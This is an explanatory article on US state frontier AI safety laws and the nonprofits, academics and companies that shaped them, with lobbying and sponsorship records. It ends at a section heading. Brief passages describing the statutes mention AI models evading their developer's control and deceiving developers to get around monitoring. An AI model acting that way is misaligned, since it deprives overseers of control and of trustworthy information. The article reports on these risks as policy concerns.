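# Nonprofits and academics as drivers of frontier AI safety legislation

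## What are frontier AI safety bills, and who takes part in making them?

Frontier AI safety bills are proposed laws that place duties on the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. The bills are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped create, or a model escaping its developer's control. In the United States, this legislation has come from the states, starting with California in 2024. Advocacy nonprofits proposed several of the bills and helped draft them. Academic researchers debated them publicly, and the companies that would have to obey them lobbied for changes, opposed them or endorsed them.

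Frontier AI safety bills are rare. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in that year's sessions. Only a dozen, in nine states, were AI safety bills, while 320 were about deepfakes. Frontier safety bills apply to a few developers, whereas bills on algorithmic discrimination, another common type, apply to any organization that uses AI tools. MultiState named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the companies New York's frontier safety bill would cover.

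Four bills have mattered most. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Crowell's alert *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

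### What counts as a frontier model

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. All three enacted laws treat a foundation model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred million billion billion additions, multiplications and similar calculations). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

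Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, but a practical one. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and the review criteria favor a simple test that outsiders can verify and that lets developers know before training whether the law will apply. Counting the operations used in training meets these criteria fairly well, and better than directly testing a model's abilities, which nobody can do until the model exists. The first widely debated version of SB 1047 tried to combine the two approaches. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill, it covered models above a computing threshold and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks.

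Bills use cost and revenue thresholds to spare smaller firms. A later text of SB 1047, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. Developers were to calculate that cost at average market prices for cloud computing, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's legislature adopted the same two tests in June 2025. The text it passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also covered smaller models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of a larger one) if the computing for them cost more than $5 million.

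SB 53 dropped the cost test and instead sorts developers by revenue. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. According to the statute's opening findings, this is meant to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. New York's final law and the Illinois law use the same two figures.

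Critics of these thresholds include Governor Newsom, who questioned in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) whether cost and computation should decide which models the state regulates. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security." The objection has some merit, but a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. In July 2026, Crowell put the number of models above it at a handful and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

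### What the bills require

All four bills center on a written safety plan, which SB 1047 called a "safety and security protocol" and SB 53 calls a "frontier AI framework." Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company, not the state, chooses the thresholds and safeguards, but it breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework.

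The plan must address catastrophic risk, which the three enacted laws define with the same figures. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. SB 1047 set its threshold at mass casualties or $500 million in damage, according to Inside Global Tech.

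SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act went beyond planning and set a condition for releasing a model. According to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, SB 1047 barred developers from making a model available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it, had a similar ban. The three enacted laws have no such ban and rely mainly on disclosure, so a company can lawfully release a risky model under them if it publishes an honest account of the model and follows its own framework.

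Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but all three states shorten it to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger to life.

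Whistleblower rules are meant to reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 forbids retaliation against "covered employees," the staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting a serious danger or a violation. Illinois has nearly the same rule. Crowell lists whistleblower protections among the obligations in all three states, but the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on them.

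In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer follows the law and its own framework. SB 1047 would have required one, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Among the enacted laws, only the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits, starting in 2028. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk.

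Penalties are much smaller than in the first drafts. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but in all three states the penalty clauses for breaking them cover only large developers.

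| Bill | Dates and fate | Developers covered | Core duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Introduced February 2024; Newsom vetoed it September 29, 2024 | Final version: models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk; ability to shut a model down; incident reports in 72 hours; audits; whistleblower protection | March 2024 version: 10% of development cost, then 30% |
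| SB 53 (California) | Introduced January 2025; Newsom signed it September 29, 2025; in force January 1, 2026 | Above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework; transparency reports; incident reports in 15 days; whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Passed June 2025; Hochul signed it December 19, 2025, and a rewritten version March 27, 2026; in force January 1, 2027 | Final version: same as SB 53 | Published framework; transparency reports; incident reports in 72 hours; registration with a new state office | As passed: $10 million, then $30 million. Final: $1 million, then $3 million |
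| SB 315 (Illinois) | Passed May 2026; Pritzker signed it July 6, 2026; in force January 1, 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 | Same as SB 53 | Published framework; transparency reports; incident reports in 72 hours; yearly independent audit; whistleblower protection | $1 million, then $3 million |

### How a bill becomes law in California

A California bill has an author, the legislator who carries it through the legislature. For SB 1047 and SB 53, that was Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. A bill may also have a sponsor, which in California means an outside group that proposes the bill, helps draft it and campaigns for it. The California Legislature's Senate floor analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists three sponsors under the heading "Source": Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project.

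The bill then goes to policy committees. Before a hearing, committee staff write an analysis that explains existing law, what the bill would change, and who supports and opposes it. In their 38-page analysis of SB 1047, which came before the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 2, 2024, staff recorded support from "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" and opposition from the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations. A group can also register as "support if amended," meaning it will support the bill if specific changes are made.

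Amendments can come at almost any point, and they range from trivial edits to changes that remake the bill. In one trivial case, Wiener agreed to strike the words "in 2024," left over from an earlier draft, from the definition of a covered model, according to a footnote in the Judiciary Committee's analysis. After one chamber passes a bill, the other repeats the process, and if the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. SB 53 took its enacted form late in this sequence. Assembly amendments of September 5, 2025, added what is now the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the Senate accepted them eight days later by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

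In New York and Illinois, "sponsor" usually means the legislator. New York's governor can delay a decision on a bill until the end of the year and sign it in exchange for a chapter amendment, a separate bill that the legislature later passes to make the agreed changes. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the RAISE Act's chapter amendment to March 27, 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that on May 21, 2026, the Illinois Senate adopted four floor amendments to SB 315 and passed it 52–5, and that the House approved it 110–0 six days later.

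### Who takes part

The advocacy nonprofits are small organizations that work on AI risk or, more broadly, on technology and the economy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode) co-sponsored SB 1047. Encode and Economic Security California Action later co-sponsored SB 53 with Secure AI Project.

Academics have taken part as public advocates and as official advisers. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists who developed modern neural networks, defended SB 1047, and other researchers attacked it. After Newsom vetoed the bill, he convened a group of researchers to recommend a policy. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Wiener changed SB 53 to bring it closer to the group's findings.

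Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, have taken different positions on the bills. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Meta called the new law "a positive step" and OpenAI also welcomed it, though neither had championed the bill. OpenAI later endorsed the Illinois bill. Trade associations and investors have opposed such legislation more consistently. The Chamber of Progress and CCIA, industry groups whose members include some of these developers, urged Newsom to veto SB 53. A developer can therefore take a mild position itself while an association it helps fund takes a harder one. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that SB 53 regulates how companies develop the technology, which in its view could squeeze out startups.

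Legislators decide which bills to sponsor and which amendments to accept, and governors can veto a bill or negotiate changes to it. Federal law could still override the resulting state laws, which is called federal preemption. Axios noted that President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

### The dispute over who shaped the laws

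On one view, only the companies that build frontier models have the knowledge and standing to shape safety rules, because they run the models, hold the test results and employ the people who design the safeguards. The text of SB 53 partly supports this view. In its findings, the legislature refers to leveraging industry expertise and credits the major developers with having already published frameworks voluntarily, as an industry best practice. On this reading, the legislature made an existing practice compulsory for all frontier developers, and the nonprofits mostly applied pressure.

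The rival view is that outsiders supplied the rules and the companies weakened them. Nonprofits sponsored both California bills, and the early drafts were stricter than the final texts. According to a September 2025 committee analysis for the California State Assembly, changes to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and dropped the requirement that developers publish risk assessments for models they use internally. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that New York's governor proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with the wording of California's weaker law, and that legislators had to negotiate to get some stronger measures restored.

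It is hard to decide between these views from the documents. Published frameworks show that developers had a practice before the law required one, but not who first pressed them to adopt it. A list of deletions from a bill also doesn't identify who wanted them, and a governor or a committee chair can have their own reasons for narrowing a bill. The answer may also change from one stage to the next, since a nonprofit that gets a bill introduced can lose control of its wording, and a company that fails to stop a bill can still rewrite its penalties.

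## How can anyone tell who shaped a bill, and what do lobbying records show?

A group can influence whether a bill is introduced, how it is worded, whether it passes, and whether it is signed and stays in force. Saying that nonprofits or developers "drove" a law therefore means little without specifying which of these stages they influenced.

Researchers and reporters trace influence in four main ways. They compare successive versions of a bill, check the final text against what each group requested, reconstruct events from dated documents and interviews, and add up spending from lobbying disclosures.

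### What political scientists have found

Much of the statistical work on interest groups concerns federal agencies, because anyone can comment in writing on a proposed rule and researchers can compare the comments with the final rule. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) made this comparison for more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of the final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as the business share of the comments rose. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations reviewed by the president's Office of Management and Budget. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied during the review, but not when only public interest groups did.

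Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) drew on histories of major policy changes and found that the groups historians credit are often advocacy groups claiming to represent the public, even though business groups are far more numerous. The comment studies reached a different result, but both may be right, because those studies begin with a draft that an agency has already written, whereas a history can begin with the campaign that put the subject on the agenda. If AI bills follow the same pattern, nonprofits should matter most in getting bills introduced and developers in settling their wording. This is uncertain because agencies must by law consider the comments they receive, while legislators have no such duty.

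Even for agencies, the evidence that comments change rules is mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Love of 854 federal rules. About two thirds of the time when agencies referred to comments, they didn't change the binding text, and they often cited comments they then rejected. Tran and colleagues also collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. This suggests that companies aren't the only ones who bring knowledge to AI policy, though a count of citations misses what developers know from their own unpublished tests.

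### Comparing versions of a bill

California publishes each amended version of a bill with its date. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between June 5 and August 22, 2024, and there were others before June. Comparing them shows what changed and between which dates, but not who wanted the change. If a duty disappears between the July 3 and August 19 versions, a letter written on August 21 can't be the cause.

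Counting amendments understates the influence of a bill's sponsors. Sponsors help write the first draft, so they succeed wherever the text stays the same, but a list of amendments omits those successes. Someone who counts only the changes to SB 1047 will see a great deal of influence from its critics and almost none from its sponsors.

This method misses anything that happens before a bill's first version. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico that software lobbyists were helping to shape California's main AI bill of that year, and that industry lobbyists were already talking to interested legislators in New York, Massachusetts and Illinois before any AI bills existed there. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions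 officials consider, came up in 15 of the interviews, more than any other channel. These are experts' impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that a good deal of influence comes too early to appear in any amendment.

Comparing texts across states can reveal copying. San Francisco Public Press (2026) found that the industry-friendly provisions in New York's amendment to the RAISE Act matched California's SB 53 by about 95 percent, with some passages identical. California's text came first, so New York copied California, but the comparison doesn't show why. A governor might copy another state's law because companies asked for it or because two matching laws are easier to defend.

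### Matching requests against the final text

Political scientists compare what a group asked for with what the final text contains, a method they call "preference attainment." It is more informative than a list of amendments because it links changes to people who wanted them. Anthropic's written requests on SB 1047 allow an unusually detailed comparison. The method works best when a request is specific and unusual, such as a definition that no other group proposed.

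Shared preferences can look like influence. Newsom might have wanted smaller fines even if no company had written to him, but the companies that asked for them would still get credit. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's argument that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the industry it covers. They also report that computational studies of large sets of comments find at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

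Groups also ask for more than they want. Suppose a developer needs three changes to a bill and requests ten, so that the bill's author can refuse seven and appear to have compromised. Counting accepted requests gives the developer a 30 percent success rate, even though it got everything it needed. A simple count also treats rewording a definition as equal to removing a ban on risky releases.

Companies don't put all their preferences in letters to lawmakers. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about SB 1047's whistleblower protections, even in their long letters to lawmakers. The companies may have had no objection, or may have preferred not to object in public. Either way, someone comparing the letters with the bill would learn almost nothing about who influenced its whistleblower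 rules.

News organizations use a cruder version. LAist's *Special interests poured more than half a billion dollars into California lobbying* (2025), a republished CalMatters analysis, counts an organization as successful if it opposed a bill that failed in the legislature or supported one that passed, even if the governor then vetoed it. By this measure, corporate lobbying succeeded about 60 percent of the time and two large labor unions nearly 70 percent. The rule works poorly for SB 1047, which passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it. Its opponents lost by the stated definition, yet the same article counts the outcome as a win for Google. The measure also ignores changes to a bill's wording, so a company that opposed a bill and got its penalties cut would still count as losing if the bill passed.

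### Dated documents and interviews

Process tracing means reconstructing a decision step by step and checking whether each event that an explanation requires happened, and in the right order. The strongest evidence would be a letter proposing particular words, an amendment soon afterwards containing them, and a statement from the bill's author explaining why they were added. Committee analyses help because each is dated and its writers don't work for a client. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for instance, describes the bill as it stood six days after its last amendments.

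Interviews can reveal motives that documents leave out. New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who carried the RAISE Act, told San Francisco Public Press that Governor Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that he could not change its mind. His account identifies who demanded the copied text, which comparing the two laws could not show, but it does not explain what persuaded the governor's office.

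People involved in a bill also have reasons to slant their accounts. Legislators may blame lobbyists for a defeat, and lobbyists and nonprofits may claim victories to satisfy clients and donors. They can also misremember events. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that last-minute lobbying had kept AB 1064, her bill on children's use of chatbots, from reaching the governor's desk, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026). But the bill did reach Governor Newsom, and the same article quotes his veto letter.

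Threats are the hardest kind of influence to trace because they can work without anyone writing them down or carrying them out. Catherine Bracy, who founded the nonprofit TechEquity, which favors AI regulation, said in CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) that legislators "see that war chest" and worry about facing it in a future election, even if no company has yet spent money against them. Bracy opposes these companies, and her claim is hard to test. If she is right, though, election spending weakens some bills from their first draft, including bills that its funders never mention.

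### What companies reported spending

In California, organizations that hire lobbyists must report their spending to the secretary of state every quarter and list the bills they lobbied on. These disclosures show that a group was active, and roughly when and on what scale. The table compares the developers' totals, mostly from CalMatters, with figures for trade associations and nonprofits.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | What the figure covers |
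|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Over $10 million | Over $3.5 million | California lobbying on all subjects |
| Meta | Nearly $366,000 in the third quarter | At least $4.6 million | California lobbying on all subjects |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 (its first year) | Over $155,000 | California lobbying on all subjects |
| Anthropic | None reported | Over $200,000 (its first year) | California lobbying on all subjects |
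| Chamber of Progress and TechNet (trade associations) | No figure | About $200,000 each in the first half | California lobbying on all subjects |
| TechEquity (nonprofit) | No figure | Nearly $200,000 | State issue advocacy |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund (sponsor of SB 1047) | $501,237 | No figure | Fees to outside lobbyists, federal and state combined |

Google and Meta far outspent OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies best known for frontier models. OpenAI spent less in 2025 than TechEquity, and also less than Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53. Spending is clearly a poor measure of a developer's opposition to safety bills, and probably of its influence, since a public letter or a call from a chief executive costs very little.

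California requires companies to report only a quarterly lobbying total (CalMatters, 2024), which can mislead readers about spending on a particular bill. Google reported more than $10.7 million for July through September 2024, nearly 90 times what it had spent in the same months of 2023, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024). Its filing lists more than 30 bills, as well as the governor's office and several state agencies, and doesn't divide the money among them. The total therefore doesn't show how much Google spent on SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed that quarter.

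Of Google's $10.7 million in lobbying spending, $7 million went to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. Both groups ran advertisements against two bills that would have made large technology platforms pay for journalism. Senator Steve Glazer, who wrote one of the bills, estimated that it would have raised $500 million a year. The remaining $950,000 or so covered everything else Google lobbied on, including SB 1047. Senator Wiener, who had reason to blame Google for his bill's defeat, said its lobbying appeared more focused on the journalism bills. On SB 1047, he said, "It was not a tidal wave of activity," and Google's efforts were mostly online and on social media. Treating the full $10.7 million as spending against SB 1047 therefore probably overstates that spending at least tenfold.

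The 2025 totals have the same problem. Google and Meta sharply increased their lobbying in the second half of that year, when SB 53 passed, but both also listed AB 1064 among their bills, as the Daily Journal noted. San Francisco Public Press wrote that Anthropic "spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence the law it ended up endorsing." CalMatters gives about the same sum as Anthropic's total for the year, so the figure is better read as the most the company could have spent on SB 53.

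Adding up filings can also count the same money twice. When Google pays a trade association to lobby, Google reports the payment and the association reports spending it. Of CCIA's nearly $7.4 million total for 2024, $7 million came from Google. The lists of bills can be unreliable too. A TechEquity filing for January to March 2025, reproduced by California Target Book, includes SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the previous September. Perhaps the group had reused an old list.

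Lobbying reports also come out too late to inform the votes they concern. Tech Oversight's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from an advocacy group critical of the industry, noted near the end of the 2025 session that filings for its busiest weeks were not yet public. The reported totals can leave out digital advertising. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* had to use Meta's advertising library to find that TechNet had spent roughly $10,000 on ads against AB 1064.

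California separately discloses "behested payments," donations that a company makes to a nonprofit at an official's request. Meta made 34 in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and legislators from both parties. Google made one, for $10,000, at Wiener's request in June 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. Newsom's spokesperson said such payments do not influence the governor or state decisions. The payments may create goodwill, but Google's single payment is weak evidence of influence on SB 53.

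### What the nonprofit sponsors reported

The sponsors' spending is harder to find than the developers'. The clearest record is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's federal tax return for 2024, reproduced by Siviq, a website that publishes nonprofit filings. The group reported spending $2,394,762, including $501,237 in lobbying fees, and listed co-sponsoring SB 1047 among its activities. Intellispect's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Inc* shows that the group paid no lobbying fees in 2023, when it spent a total of $139,139.

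This nonprofit appears to have spent more than three times as much on lobbying in 2024 as OpenAI reported in California. That comparison overstates the difference because the nonprofit's figure combines federal and state work, while OpenAI's covers only one state. It also leaves out the nonprofit's staff salaries, which its return lists separately from the fees it paid to outside lobbyists. Still, the figures show that SB 1047's sponsors had professional lobbying support. They also show that the group had far less money than the largest companies, as its entire budget for the year was less than a quarter of what Google spent in three months.

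Records for the other sponsors are less complete. Encode has reported $90,000 for lobbying Congress across three filings, according to Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*. That total doesn't measure its work on California bills, and one filing in the U.S. Senate's database lists defense among its subjects. CalMatters' legislative database profile, *Economic Security Project Action*, records that Economic Security California Action testified on SB 53 in March and September 2025 but gives no lobbying expenses. The CalMatters tallies contain no state lobbying figure for either group or for Secure AI Project. These records therefore don't allow a full comparison of the two sides' spending on SB 1047 or SB 53.

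### What stays hidden

California does not require anyone to disclose which legislators' offices or staff a lobbyist met, or which lobbyist worked on which bill. The state's Legislative Open Records Act also exempts lawmakers' correspondence, so if a company or a rival legislator proposed the late changes to SB 53 in writing, the public has no right to see the proposal. While investigating those changes, San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener for documents about contact with industry representatives. Wiener did not respond, and officials in the legislature declined to release anything. In New York, the governor and legislators likewise do not have to disclose the details of their negotiations over chapter amendments.

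The California exemption protects nonprofits as much as companies. Sponsors' early drafts and developers' suggested edits stay private unless someone chooses to release them, and groups tend to release letters that make them look reasonable. Public letters are therefore the best available record of what each side was willing to request openly, but they are poor evidence of what it asked for in private.

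## Which nonprofits sponsored the California bills, and how independent are they?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, but Senator Wiener's interest in AI safety came first. In a podcast interview (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, *Scaling Laws*, 2025), Wiener said that people he trusted, including AI lab employees and startup founders, asked to talk with him about AI safety. He went to a series of dinners and salons, where guests worried that too much depended on the labs' non-binding pledges. Some of the earliest pressure for a law therefore came from AI developers' employees, apparently acting for themselves.

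### Who wrote SB 1047?

In September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294, an "intent bill," an outline that a legislator publishes to gather comments before writing the full text. TIME reported that the bill was less than three pages long and did not specify a computing threshold. Wiener had not decided whether companies or individual staff should be liable, or which agency would enforce the rules. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, his office named one organization it had consulted, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose founder, Paul Christiano, praised the proposal.

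Wiener then looked for groups to help turn the outline into a bill. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that Wiener got in touch with all three future sponsors. Calvin said they worked on putting "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. The table compares the outline with the bill's text of March 20, 2024, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarized for its first hearing.

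| Subject | SB 294, September 2023 | SB 1047, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above a computing threshold, number left open | Above 10^26 operations, or similar performance |
| Safety plan | Developers disclose the risks they test for and their planned responses | Written protocol, plus a safety determination certified under penalty of perjury |
| Oversight | An unnamed reviewing body, with audits as needed | A new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology |
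| Shutdown | No mention in the announcement | Developers must be able to shut a model down |
| Cloud companies | Identity checks on customers buying enough computing to train a frontier model | The same checks, with records kept for seven years |
| Whistleblowers | No mention in the announcement | Protection for employees who report violations |
| Public computing | CalCompute | CalCompute |

The outline already contained most of the main ideas. The sponsors' main work was turning them into duties that a company could follow or break. The most elaborate was the "positive safety determination." Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping to make a weapon that causes mass casualties, while leaving a safety margin and allowing for later modifications by others. If it could, it certified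 this to the state. If it couldn't, it had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol before training, and then test the finished model.

Other people wrote parts of the bill too. The 10^26 threshold matched one in President Biden's executive order on AI. Committee staff worked with Wiener and others to draft a new definition of artificial intelligence for California's many AI bills to share. In June, further committee amendments placed the Frontier Model Division under a five-member board and required third-party audits from 2028, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

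One definition in the March text would have benefited groups like the sponsors. Developers had to follow "covered guidance," which included safety practices generally recognized by experts "in academia or the nonprofit sector." So standards that a research nonprofit helped establish could have become legal duties for much larger developers.

Accounts differ on who wrote the bill. Friedman claimed in *California's Controversial AI Bill*, a critical July 2024 article in the technology publication Pirate Wires, that the Action Fund wrote it "in all but name." Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, credited Dan Hendrycks, the founder and director of the Center for AI Safety, with "a big role in drafting" it. But Calvin said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a May 2024 podcast debate, that the sponsors gave technical advice while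 Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions.

Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts of who wrote the bill. Critics wanted it to look like an outside group's work, and a sponsor gains nothing by taking credit from its legislator. The documents are consistent with an account between the two, in which Wiener's office set the outline, the sponsors wrote much of the technical detail, and Wiener's office approved it. Nobody has published the working drafts, so it isn't possible to tell which clauses Hendrycks wrote himself.

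Wiener says industry had a chance to comment early. He told Frazier and colleagues that he texted a link to the intent bill to venture capitalists and senior technology executives and got very little response. He said he also sent a draft of SB 1047 to people who later opposed it, and that some of them told him it looked reasonable. He was answering accusations of secrecy, and he declined to name the recipients, which makes the claim hard to check.

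### What each sponsor supplied

The Center for AI Safety is a research organization best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. US tax law limits lobbying by charities, so the Center set up a separate Action Fund. Calvin said it did so partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help. He later told Pirate Wires that the Center created the fund after Wiener approached it about co-sponsoring a bill. In both accounts, a legislator's interest helped create the lobbying group. The Action Fund supplied most of the technical expertise.

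Encode Justice, a youth movement founded by Sneha Revanur, supplied organizers. It had about a thousand young members across every inhabited continent, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill and relied partly on anonymous sources in the campaign. The blog also quoted Dean Ball, a policy researcher and critic of the bill, who said Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Ball objected that many of these actors knew little about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. He may be right, but a sponsor's job is to find supporters, and a Hollywood union carries weight with a California governor even if its members aren't worried about catastrophic risk.

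Economic Security California Action, an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, came from a different political tradition. Its main concern was that a few companies control the computing power needed to build AI. CalCompute was meant to give university researchers, startups and community groups access to a public computing cluster. Economic Security California Action (2024) argued that AI built to serve the public "rather than to achieve market dominance" could not rely on the usual business practices. After the veto, the Economic Security Project complained in a CalMatters commentary (2025) that CalCompute had been "hidden in the bill" while the safety rules got the attention.

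This group probably adopted CalCompute from Wiener and kept it from being dropped, although Astral Codex Ten wrote that the group came up with the idea and that "some kind of deal" then merged its wish list with that of the safety groups. Wiener's September 2023 outline already contained CalCompute, which his office traced to a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. According to Calvin, Wiener contacted the sponsors only after publishing that outline, though the group may have advised him earlier.

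### What the sponsors did while the bill moved

The sponsors' public work began when Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His office published *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* with statements from all three groups and endorsements from Hinton, Bengio, startup founders and a retired Air Force general. Hendrycks then posted a long explanation of the bill online. It linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that urged readers to contact their legislators.

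Wiener recalled that there was little public debate for about three months, until several large accounts on X attacked the bill. Answering critics then became a large part of the sponsors' work. Calvin debated Ball on *The Cognitive Revolution* in May and again in its episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, after Wiener had amended the text. On 80,000 Hours, Calvin responded to the claim that the bill would send startup founders to prison. He said the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, and that the perjury clause, which Wiener had since removed, punished deliberate lies and not honest mistakes.

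Hendrycks testified before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2. The sponsors also helped with negotiations. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener had accepted a good fraction of Anthropic's requests, some in a different form. The bill kept changing, and supporters had to explain the changes. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a page on a campaign website, said that the Frontier Model Division had been removed and that developers would instead publish their safety protocols and send them to the attorney general.

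The sponsors had compromised before any of this bargaining started. Calvin said that many people in AI safety wanted licensing, strict liability (responsibility for harm even when no one was careless) or government testing, and that the bill had none of these. The drafts therefore don't show everything the safety groups gave up.

In September, the campaign turned to the governor. After he vetoed the bill, its sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) published *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The statement reported more than 4,000 calls to his office and more than 7,000 signatures on a petition from Accountable Tech, another nonprofit. It listed over 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and over 180 artists as supporters. These are the sponsors'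 own counts, and they counted supporters broadly, including the California legislature and, based on a poll, 77 percent of the state's voters.

### Why the sponsors changed for SB 53

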